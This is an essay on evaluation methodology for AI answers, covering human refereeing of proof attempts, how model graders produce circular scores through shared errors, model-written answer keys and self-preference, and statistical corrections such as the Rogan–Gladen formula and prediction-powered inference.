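Some answers need no referee. In First Proof's second batch, five answers included an admission that they were incomplete, and two reached the wrong conclusion. If the evaluation gives no credit for partial progress, someone with the answer key can fail all seven before an expert reads them.

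The evaluator should also choose the referees, or ask someone with no stake in the result to do it. OpenAI chose the head of the Yang–Mills committee, who chose the other members. They are clearly experts, but the developer of a model shouldn't decide who marks its answers.

### How many referees

Adding a second referee helps more than adding any later one. Suppose that one fatal error in ten is too hard for any specialist in the field to find in the time available, and that each referee independently misses 30% of the rest. One referee will miss 37% of the fatal errors, two together will miss 18%, three 12% and four 11%. After the third, money is better spent on a different kind of check, such as a Lean proof of the hardest step or a referee from a neighbouring field.

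These figures assume that an answer fails if one referee finds a fault, but averaging scores can let it pass anyway. The third batch used a scale from −1 to 1 and passed answers that averaged at least 0.5 for correctness, so an answer that received 1 from one referee and 0 from the other would pass even if the second had found a real gap. I prefer the second batch's procedure, in which editors read the referees' reasons and decided. When referees disagree, the editor should send the alleged fault to both of them and ask whether it is real.

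Evaluators can instead drop the answers on which referees disagreed, as *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does in a test of automatic graders built from the second batch. This makes the labels more reliable, but the test can't show how a grader would handle the answers that were hardest to judge.

### "Not checkable" is not "wrong"

A journal can reject a paper because nobody can follow it, since explaining the proof is the author's job. In an evaluation, the same verdict would not distinguish a wrong answer from one that referees could not follow. Lee's colleague would have rejected the manuscript he read, but he had not shown that its theorem was false or its proof unsound. None of First Proof's four grades is specifically for answers that referees cannot follow. On problem 8, referees found parts of the UCLA answer either incomprehensible or seriously incomplete,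 and it received a grade of major revisions.

An evaluator should therefore add a fifth verdict, "not checkable". To mark an answer wrong, a referee should have to name a false step, or a missing one that would take substantial work to supply. A referee who can't do that, and can't confirm the proof either, should choose "not checkable" and record how long they spent and where they got stuck. The evaluator can then decide whether another specialist or another week might settle it. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) has a similar label, "Incomplete", for reviews without enough evidence for a judgement, although its reviewers are language models.

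An answer that is not checkable should earn no credit, or a system could gain by writing proofs that nobody can follow. But the evaluator should report the share of uncheckable answers separately, because writing unreadable proofs is a different weakness from writing false ones.

In the third batch, a blank or openly partial answer scored zero for correctness, while a wrong one could score below zero. If a correct proof earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, a system that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points, so it should submit only if it is more likely right than wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the ten problems and received zero for each. The referees therefore had five fewer answers to read.

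### Reporting a score before every verdict is in

Suppose a system has given 100 answers, and referees have accepted 50, rejected 30 and not yet decided on 20. Its score lies between 50% and 70%. Leaving out the undecided answers gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, which assumes that they are correct as often as the others. They probably aren't typical, because referees tend to finish the clear cases first. If a second system has 60 acceptances, 35 rejections and 5 undecided answers, its score lies between 60% and 65%, so nobody yet knows which system is better.

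Missing answers should also be reported separately. The editors' verdicts gave ProofCouncil six passes in the second batch, and a technical fault lost one of its other answers. Abouzaid and colleagues thought it plausible that the lost answer would have been essentially flawless. First Proof's press release for the third batch describes ProofCouncil's nine correct answers as two more than before, which fits an earlier score of seven, not six. It is safer to report the earlier score as six out of ten, with one answer missing.

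The range also holds only if the verdicts already given stand. In February, OpenAI's count of likely correct proofs fell from at least six to at least five within a week. Evaluators should date provisional scores and set a deadline for verdicts before grading starts. Answers still undecided at the deadline should be marked "not checkable" and kept in the total.

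## When a model grades models: how a score becomes circular

A language model can grade a long answer in any field within minutes, so evaluators who run out of human referees often use one as a grader. But the grader may make the same mistakes as the models it grades. If no independent evidence corrects those mistakes, the evaluation is circular. A high score may then mean that a model knows the answers, or only that it shares its grader's mistakes.

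A score can become circular in several ways. A model may grade its own answers or those of another model from the same developer. Models may write the reference answers or decide which candidate tasks to keep. Evaluation builders may take agreement among several models as proof that an answer is right, or test a model grader only against other model graders.

### How shared mistakes reverse a ranking

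Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 70 correctly. A model grader accepts 95% of the correct answers from either model. It shares many of A's mistakes, so it accepts half of A's wrong answers but only 10% of B's:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 70 |
| Correct answers that the grader accepts | 57 | 66.5 |
| Wrong answers that the grader accepts | 20 | 3 |
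| Score | 77% | 69.5% |

The grader scores A, the worse model, 7.5 points above B. More questions would only make this wrong ranking look more certain. The grader's overall accuracy does not reveal the problem either. It grades 77% of A's answers and 93.5% of B's correctly, and the average of about 85% sounds respectable. The ranking reverses if the grader accepts more than about 31% of A's wrong answers.

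*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) had nine models grade free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions without a reference answer. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model did worse on a multiple-choice version of the same questions (41% correct, against 51% for Llama). If those scores also hold for the free-text answers, and if the grader accepted 95% of the correct ones, it accepted about 54% of the small Qwen model's wrong answers and 38% of the Llama model's.

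To see whether this was a general pattern, Goel and colleagues needed to measure how alike two models are. Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity. For example, if two models each answer 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 49% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 3%, so they will agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, which is halfway between 52% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' measure works this way, except that it compares the probabilities the models assign to each option, not only their final choices.

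All nine graders gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is expected, since an accurate grader will resemble other accurate models, which deserve high scores. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained. Choosing a grader from another company therefore doesn't remove the problem if that company's model makes the same mistakes.

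### Self-preference, or better answers?

A model may give its own answers high marks because they are good or because it favours its own work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews attempts to separate the two explanations. Some researchers use tasks with verifiable answers, so that they can tell when a grader has favoured a wrong answer from its own model family. Others adjust for the quality of the answers and still find that graders favour models from their own family. The preference also appears when graders have to follow a rubric.

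*FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, left Claude Sonnet 4.6 out of one analysis because the grader paired with it showed significant self-evaluation bias. It also found that a detailed rubric raised the correlation between the model grader's scores and those of human experts from 0.20 to 0.62, but the grader still consistently overestimated the quality of the models' work. Even with a rubric that lists what to look for, a grader may be unable to tell whether a figure in the answer is right.

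### When many models agree

If several models from different developers reach the same answer, it seems natural to trust it. How much trust it deserves depends on how often models make the same mistake, which Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured on two public leaderboards. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong, and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option:

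| | HELM leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong option, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models chose wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend with their own measure. As models improve, agreement between them may therefore become weaker evidence that the remaining answers are right.

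Some of these shared errors may be errors in the answer key, as when several models agreed on a 12-digit answer that FrontierMath had marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, that all 37 tested models failed. On one of them, all 37 chose the same one of nine wrong options, and on six others, 36 models chose the same wrong option. Either the models share an error or the key is wrong, and someone has to check the question to find out which, because testing more models can't settle it.

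Shared errors also reduce what an evaluator gains from a panel of graders. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model graders, and concluded that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for correlated measurements gives the same result. For *n* graders whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent graders is

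*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

which is 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5. With a hundred such graders the result would be 4.6, and no number of them would take it past 4.8 (1 divided by 0.21).

An evaluator who ignores shared errors will have too much confidence in small differences between systems. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues made, one system seemed significantly better than another until they accounted for these errors.

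A panel with different kinds of graders may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of grader, and finds that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study could not establish why. The graders may have learned the same false things in training, read the rubric too literally, or missed unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. If unwritten conventions are the cause, the evaluator can fix the problem by adding them to the rubric. A better model would not help, because it could not know the conventions either.

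### Answer keys that models write

A mistake in an answer key affects the score of every model tested on that question, while a model's grading mistake affects only one answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) reviewed the reference answers that GPT-4 had written for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a popular benchmark. Fifteen answers (37.5%) were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

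Suppose a model writes the key for 100 questions and gets 80 right. If each question has only one correct answer, a perfect model will score 80%, because its answers to the other 20 won't match the key. A copy of the model that wrote the key will score 100%.

The same key inflates the scores of weaker models. Suppose a model answers 60 of the 100 questions correctly, 55 of the 80 with sound keys and 5 of the 20 with wrong keys. It loses the 5 points for correct answers that the key marks wrong. But if its answers to the other 15 questions with wrong keys match the key 60% of the time, it gains 9 points. It therefore scores 64% against the perfect model's 80%, a gap of 16 points when the real gap is 40.

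Kim and colleagues saw this pattern when they used the answers of each company's best model as an answer key. Each key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that wrote it, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger models. This is particularly bad for evaluations of new frontier models, which are the most likely to be better than the model that wrote the key.

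### Grading with and without a reference answer

The best evidence on how much a trustworthy key helps comes from experiments in which the same graders mark the same answers with and without one. Krumdick and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 questions with worked solutions, and added the 40 MT-Bench questions after correcting their keys. Six models produced 1,200 answers, and people marked each answer three times. The team dropped the 14% on which the markers reached no clear verdict, then tested how well five model graders agreed with the human markers on the rest.

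Cohen's kappa measures how closely the graders matched the experts. It is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. Without a correct reference, graders agreed well with the experts only on questions the graders could answer themselves. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references to choose between two solutions, its kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.16 on the questions it had got wrong. With an expert's reference, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could grade better than GPT-4o did without one.

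A person does not have to write the reference, as long as somebody competent has checked it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference:

| Reference that the grader received | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified by a person | 0.61 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 |

A reference answer that a model writes and a person verifies gives most of the benefit of one written by a person. But a wrong reference is worse than none, so using an unchecked answer key is risky.

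Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found a similar difference in mathematics, using problems whose final answers a program can compare with the key. On a scale much like kappa, DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, had an agreement with the program of 0.72 when it graded unaided and 0.98 when it had the reference answer. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, about 1/400 of the size, reached 0.97 with the reference. On science and general-knowledge questions, more than 80% of the errors that frontier models made as unaided graders were false passes.

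These experiments show that models can apply an answer key, but not that the key is right. The people who marked the science questions for Chandak and colleagues also compared answers with the reference answer, so if that was wrong, they and the grader would have made the same mistake.

The most recent of these experiments has an unusually solid key. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of devices made in a certain way, and computed the answers from a database of 45,441 experimental records. Six systems, all running on the model Qwen3-14B, gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. The graders then marked them with the key, with the material the systems had retrieved, or with nothing but the question and answer:

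| Grader | What it received | True-pass rate | False-pass rate | Reported score (true score 20.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Key | 97.7% | 0.1% | 20.1% |
| | Retrieved material | 66.8% | 8.9% | 20.8% |
| | Question and answer only | 69.3% | 11.1% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Key | 83.4% | 10.3% | 25.2% |
| | Retrieved material | 59.1% | 30.1% | 36.0% |
| | Question and answer only | 58.9% | 45.7% | 48.4% |

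Claude's kappa was 0.982 with the answer key and 0.557 without it. Adding the retrieved material raised it only to 0.576, since the systems had retrieved at most eight passages per question, too few to confirm a median over hundreds of papers. Yet the score Claude reported with the retrieved material, 20.8%, was almost exactly right, because it wrongly rejected a third of the correct answers and wrongly accepted enough incorrect ones to make up for them. An evaluator who compared only the totals would have thought the grader excellent.

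When Qwen3-14B graded without the answer key, it ranked the worst of the six systems first. That system had no access to the literature and was right only 4.2% of the time, but Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of its wrong answers. Qwen3-14B had also written those answers from memory, so it was in effect checking its memory against itself. The smaller Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the same wrong answers. Shared memory is a likely explanation, though any weak grader may also readily accept a plausible number.

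Besides supplying missing knowledge, the key settled whether to count devices that stack several cells, or measurements made under indoor light, which some questions left open. Part of the drop in agreement without the key is therefore due to unclear questions, and a careful human expert working without it would also have disagreed with it sometimes.

### Graders that overrule the key

A reference answer can prevent circular scoring only if the grader follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by deliberately putting wrong answers into the key. If the recorded answer to a question was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, they might change it to Jens Lehmann or to a random person. They then gave the grader one answer that matched the changed reference and one that matched the original. A grader that followed the key would accept the first and reject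 the second, regardless of what it had learned in training.

Many of the 13 graders didn't follow the reference they were given. On science questions with randomly changed references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the answers in this test match the reference, so a grader that rejected everything would score 50%. The most common error was rejecting an answer that agreed with the reference. When Lee and colleagues changed the reference to the answer the grader would have given, the problem almost disappeared. Detailed instructions and worked examples did not fix it.

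Newer models did much better. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, and a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before it answers lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Random replacements are also an extreme test, since nobody would accidentally enter a footballer's name as the answer to a chemistry question. With more plausible replacements, GPT-4o lost 22 points on the science questions.

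In a real evaluation, this behaviour matters when the key and the grader disagree. A grader that overrules a wrong key may do some good by accident, but one that overrules a correct key restores the error the key was meant to correct. An evaluator can find out which graders overrule the key by changing some reference answers, as Lee and colleagues did, and checking whether the verdicts change with them. A grader that detects a possible error in the key should report it separately and still mark against the key, so that a person can decide.

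### Testing a grader against other graders

Builders often support their choice of grader by showing that a second model gives similar verdicts. This shows whether the choice of grader changes the scores, but agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are correct, because two copies of one model would agree on everything, including their mistakes.

Agreement between model graders can be less informative than it looks. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), a corporate finance benchmark, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers. Their average marks for citations in business briefs were almost identical, at 0.99 to 1.00 on a scale up to 1. But GPT-5.2 gave all 25 briefs the same mark, so its marks don't show whether it can tell a well-sourced brief from a badly sourced one. The two graders' rankings of the briefs for clarity, recency and relevance were largely unrelated.

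*AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents remember long tasks, also compared its grader with people. At least two people marked each of 300 answers, and the grader, Qwen3-32B, matched their verdicts on 92.67%, with a 95% interval from about 89% to 95%. It also agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of the same answers. Only the agreement with people is evidence that the verdicts are right, and that evidence is limited because the people had the reference answers in front of them and were checking how well the grader applied the key.

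People's grades are independent evidence only if they judge the answers for themselves. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who merely correct a model's grading can end up approving it without checking it properly. People should therefore mark the answers before they see the model's verdicts, just as reviewers of candidate tasks should attempt a question before they see its reference answer.

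### UQ: model graders for unsolved questions

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark with no answer key. It consists of 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, that had gone unanswered for at least two years. Most are about science, including mathematics, and the others range from programming to history, mythology and science fiction.

The team started from about 3 million unanswered questions and used simple rules, such as a minimum number of views and votes, to cut them to 33,916. Models then chose which of these to keep. GPT-4o attempted each question, and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, judged whether the question was clear, solvable and objective, and how likely GPT-4o's answer was to be correct. The filter removed a question if o4-mini's estimates of that likelihood averaged above 40%. That left 7,685 questions, from which people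 selected the final 500.

o4-mini judged whether each question met the standards for clarity, solvability and objectivity, and the filter discarded every question that failed. The remaining questions were therefore certain to score 100% on those standards. The test of difficulty has a less obvious flaw, which appears when GPT-4o gives a wrong answer and o4-mini makes the same mistake. o4-mini then marks the answer correct, and the filter discards the question as too easy. The filter therefore tends to remove questions on which the two models share a false belief, which are among the most useful ones for a test.

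Nie and colleagues designed "validators" to grade answers without a key. The main one has three stages. A model first reads only the answer, infers what question it responds to, and compares that question with the real one. It then looks for errors of fact, arithmetic or logic. Finally, it judges whether the answer as a whole is correct and complete. At each stage the model gives three verdicts, and the answer advances only if all three are favourable. The aim is to eliminate wrong answers before people spend time on them, not to prove that the remaining answers are right.

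The team tested various validators on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, hiding the key from the graders. According to the key, only 65 of the 500 answers were right. The published rates imply the following numbers:

| Validator | Right answers accepted (of 65) | Wrong answers accepted (of 435) | Share of accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one simple question | 59 | 386 | 13% |
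| OpenAI's o3, one simple question | 51 | 195 | 21% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 16 | 24 | 40% |

The strictest of these cut false passes from 386 to 24 but also lost three-quarters of the right answers. Its verdicts were correct 85.4% of the time, the best result of any validator, but a program that rejected every answer would have scored 87%. Adding stages did not reliably help. With five rounds instead of three, o3 accepted fewer right answers, and a smaller share of what it accepted was right. Some of the apparent false passes may have been correct, since many reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam are wrong.

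Nie and colleagues then ran eight models on the 500 unsolved questions. For 144 of them, at least one answer passed the validator. People were able to check answers to 91 of these questions and found a correct answer to 10. Across the eight models, they confirmed 11 of the 106 answers they checked.

Most of the answers that passed were wrong mainly because so few of the answers tested were correct. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers to unsolved questions are correct. If the strictest validator in the table keeps its true-pass rate of 25% and false-pass rate of 5.5%, it will accept 5 of the 20 correct answers and 54 of the 980 wrong ones. About 8% of the accepted answers will then be correct, compared with 40% in the test on Humanity's Last Exam, even though both pass rates are the same.

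The validators also could not check sources, because their models had no web search. A common fault in the answers that passed was citing a work that does not exist. If an invented reference fits the argument, it contains no contradiction for the models to detect.

The real success rate may be higher than 11 in 106. It is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right, so people tended to settle the wrong ones first. But even if all 87 unchecked answers were correct, only 51% of the 193 model answers that passed would be correct.

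The pass rates are also unreliable for ranking the models. In the test with known answers, Gemini greatly overrated itself, OpenAI's models overrated one another, and Claude overrated everyone. The three-stage process with o3 removed most of this bias and ranked the models correctly, but weaker validators gave erratic rankings, and each of four models came first under at least one of them. On the unsolved questions, o3 passed the validator 44 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 25 times, yet people confirmed 1 of 25 answers from o3 and 3 of 10 from Gemini. Those numbers are too small to show that Gemini is better, but they are a good reason not to rank models by pass rate. Nie and colleagues draw the same conclusion and rank models only by answers that people have verified.

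### Whether all model grading is circular

A model's verdict on another model can be worth something even without a person to confirm it, because checking can be easier than solving. A model that can't find the factors of 8,051 can still multiply 83 by 97 to check whether they are correct. UQ relies on the same idea. When o3 judged each answer in the test using one simple question, it accepted 78% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts gave some information about which answers were right.

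Nie and colleagues also argue that as models become more capable, their validation improves faster than their answering. They report that o3 answered 20% of the test questions correctly but judged 65% of other models' answers correctly. The 65% is less impressive than it sounds. The other models were weaker than o3 and presumably gave even fewer correct answers, so a grader that rejected every answer would have been right about 80% of the time.

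The reply works only for some tasks. You can't quickly check a claimed trend in solar-cell efficiency without the records behind it, and Claude's verdicts without the key were little better than chance on questions about trends and comparisons. The financial questions also seem to have been hard to check, since graders without references did well mainly where they could find the answer themselves. A builder who wants to rely on easy checking should first test the grader on similar tasks with known answers, to confirm that it accepts far more right answers than wrong ones.

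The other reply is that a grader can use evidence that doesn't come from the models. One can test for this by imagining that the models all share a false belief and asking whether anything in the evaluation would expose it. An expert's reference answer, a program's output, a measurement or a later event could expose it, but a second model with the same belief could not. The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath passes this test because people decided which of the flagged problems were faulty.

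Retrieved facts can also help if they are relevant to the question. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes 26 answers that did not match an incomplete key but that human annotators found factually correct. Model graders given only the key scored these answers about 0.3 out of 1 on average. With retrieved facts, the averages rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. In the same study, graders that used only the key were too strict on 66 of 624 answers and too lenient on 5. So it is reasonable to accept answers that match a good key and look for outside evidence only for those that don't.

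Outside evidence helps a grader catch only the errors that it bears on. One of the six solar-cell systems could query the database, and without the answer key Claude accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers. When Claude could read a log of the queries and their results, it noticed mistakes such as a mean used in place of a median, and the figure fell to 26.0%. With the answer key, it fell to 0.8%. The log doesn't expose every error, because a badly chosen query can look like a successful one.

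References suit questions with one correct answer that can be worded in many ways, but a proof, a translation or a program can be right in ways that no reference covers. If the task is to produce any network with a certain property, testing for the property is easier than comparing the answer with someone else's network.

When evaluators have independent evidence for only some of the answers, they can use those answers to measure the grader's errors. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring these errors separately for each combination of grader and tested model. In the example of models A and B, the grader accepted 20 of A's 40 wrong answers and 3 of B's 30, which is 33% of the two models' wrong answers combined. An evaluator who corrected both scores with that combined rate would still rank A first.

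## Correcting a model grader with a small expert-checked sample

Experts may be able to mark 100 answers even if they can't mark all 2,000. Comparing their verdicts with the grader's on those 100 shows how often the grader accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. An evaluator can use these two rates to correct the score the grader gives for all 2,000.

### Working back from the score

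A grader's score combines the correct answers it accepts with the wrong ones it lets through. Separating the two takes one line of algebra:

true accuracy = (observed score − false-pass rate) ÷ (true-pass rate − false-pass rate).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to model graders.

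Model A's grader often makes the same mistakes as A. It accepted 95% of A's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones, which gave A a score of 77%. The corrected score is (77 − 50) ÷ (95 − 50), or 60%, which is A's real accuracy. If the experts had measured the false-pass rate on easier answers, where the grader accepts only 20% of the wrong ones, the formula would have given (77 − 20) ÷ (95 − 20), or 76%, which is almost as wrong as the original score.

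The formula also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by the gap between the two rates. A's gap is 0.45, so any error in the numerator more than doubles. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports the same problem with a grader whose gap was about 0.44. If the experts mark 100 of A's answers and find 60 correct and 40 wrong, the 95% interval around the corrected score extends about 16 points either way. If the evaluator used only the experts' 100 verdicts, the interval would extend about 10 points either way.

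A correction that is accurate on average can still give a worse estimate than the expert labels alone. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a grader that recognises right and wrong answers equally well must be correct at least 85% of the time before the correction can improve on those labels, even with unlimited grader verdicts. At 85%, the correction helps only for models that score close to 50%. None of the seven graders tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

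### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference, wastes less of the experts' work. It takes the grader's average on all the answers the experts haven't marked, then adds the experts' average minus the grader's on the answers they have. In a typical sample of 100 of A's answers, the experts accept 60 and the grader accepts 77, so the difference is −17 points. If the grader accepts 77% of another 2,000 answers, adding the difference gives an estimate of 60%.

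The method helps when the 100 answers happen to be atypical. Suppose 64 of them are correct, so the experts alone would report 64%. But the grader will usually also accept more of this sample than of a typical one, about 79 answers, so the difference is −15 points and the estimate is 62%.

To see how much the grader's verdicts are worth, compare variances:

- The experts' 100 verdicts alone have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100, or 0.0024.
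- The grader's average over 2,000 answers contributes 0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 2,000, or about 0.00009.
- The experts and the grader disagree on 23% of answers (3% are correct answers the grader rejects, and 20% are wrong ones it accepts). The average difference over 100 answers therefore has a variance of (0.23 − 0.17²) ÷ 100, or about 0.0020.

The last two add up to 0.0021, which is what about 114 expert labels would give on their own. The two thousand grader verdicts therefore helped as much as about 14 more expert labels would have.

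A weighted average of this estimate and the experts' own average is more precise, and *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives the best weights. For A, they are about 58% and 42%, which makes the result as precise as an average of about 135 expert labels instead of 100. The 95% interval shrinks from 9.6 points either way to 8.3. Unlimited grader verdicts would raise the 135 only to 138, because the experts' small sample still limits how well the grader's errors can be measured.

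In practice the evaluator has to estimate the best weights from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows, for a simplified case, that the method therefore helps only above a minimum number of labels. If the grader's verdicts are unrelated to the experts', the method does worse than using the labels alone.

Prediction-powered inference also needs the marked answers to be a random sample of the answers being scored. Suppose the experts mark a batch in which A is right 80% of the time, and the grader's two rates are the same as before. The average difference is only −6 points, and the estimate is 71%. The Rogan–Gladen formula still gives 60%, because it takes only the two rates from the marked sample. An evaluator who has to reuse an old sample may therefore prefer the formula, but only if there is good evidence that the rates haven't changed.

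### A separate sample for each model

Measuring a grader's rates once and applying them to every model can make a comparison less accurate. With the combined false-pass rate of 33% for both A and B, the formula puts A at 71% and B at 59%. This widens A's lead from 7.5 points to 12, even though B is the better model.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, was poor at judging either model, but much worse with Gemma. Its true-pass rate exceeded its false-pass rate by 38 points on Qwen's answers and by only 9 on Gemma's. The methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

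| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's scores, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, rates shared between models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only prediction-powered inference put Gemma clearly ahead, and it overstated the lead so much that its interval misses the true 4.8.

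Fiedler recommends publishing, with intervals, both rates for each model and the difference between the models' gaps. A large difference is a reason not to use the same rates for both models, but a small one is weaker evidence for sharing them than it seems. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero and the two models were almost exactly tied, yet the formula with shared rates still gave Qwen a significant 8.9-point lead.

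### At most twice the labels

Dorner and colleagues prove that a weak grader's verdicts can at most halve the number of expert labels needed. This limit applies when the grader agrees with the experts on at least half of the answers, but no more often than the tested model is right. It holds for any number of verdicts and any unbiased method of combining them with the expert labels.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a grader with 90% accuracy misjudges 10 of the answers. At best, the grader rejects all 10 wrong answers along with 10 right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and each expert label combined with the grader's verdicts is as informative as about 1.8 expert labels alone. If the grader instead accepts 5 of the wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones, each label is as informative as about 1.25 alone.

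The general limit is 1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the experts'. Under the theorem's condition *ρ*² can't exceed one half, so the limit is two. Dorner and colleagues assume that every answer is either right or wrong, that the experts' verdicts are true, and that the experts mark a random sample. They also assume that the estimator doesn't use the questions' content to predict where the grader will fail.

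The condition fits a new frontier model graded by an older one, on tasks that are about as hard to mark as to answer. Neither A nor B meets it. A's grader agrees with the experts on 77% of answers and A is right on only 60%, so the theorem would allow a larger saving than A gets. The grader is useful where it doesn't share the model's mistakes. For B, the same grader agrees with the experts on 93.5% of answers, and adding 2,000 of its verdicts with the best weights makes an estimate from 100 expert labels as precise as one from about 314 expert labels alone.

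Easier marking is therefore the main way around the bound. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit on the saving from prediction-powered inference rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Dorner and colleagues also consider graders that give a probability instead of a verdict, and sampling separately from different groups of questions. Both can help, but in their experiments neither usually raised the saving above a factor of two for frontier models.

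Their experiments with ordinary verdicts gave similar results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the saving stayed below two, often far below, except when the flagship models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader, the saving sometimes came close to two but never reached it.

High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee any saving. If a model is right 95% of the time and a grader accepts 95% of its answers at random, the grader will agree with the experts on about 90% of answers and give the right score on average, but its verdicts will contain no information about which answers are correct.

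Later work weakens the case for using a panel of graders to escape the bound. The theorem applies to a panel's majority verdict just as it does to a single grader's, so a panel helps only if it is more accurate than its members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which presents its findings as complementing the theorem, found that a panel of nine did no better than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 graders were worth only about two independent votes by a similar measure.

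### A grader that passed the last exam

Even an excellent result on one set of tasks may be weak evidence of how a model grader will do on the next. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, September 2026) compared model graders with people on two university exams, one in computer vision (570 students) and one in machine learning (1,038 students). Two people had independently marked each student's exam. The models received the question, the rubric and a reference solution, and the researchers measured how far the models' marks were from the average of the two human marks.

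Seventeen open-weight models graded both exams, one on computer vision and one on machine learning. The correlation between their errors on the two exams was −0.07, so the ranking on one exam did not help in choosing a grader for the other. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was the worst of the 17 on computer vision but statistically tied for the best on machine learning.

The effect of the grading instructions also differed between exams. Habibullah and colleagues added a preamble telling the graders to be harsh and to give no partial credit for work that did not run correctly. On the computer vision exam, the preamble helped none of the 17 models and made 14 unusable. On the machine learning exam, it improved seven that had been marking too generously, because it offset some of that error. Instructions tuned on the machine learning exam would therefore have been wrong for the computer vision exam.

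The strongest commercial models were steadier. On both exams, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were closer to the human average than the two human graders were to each other, but Claude Opus 5 was closer only on machine learning. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their error.

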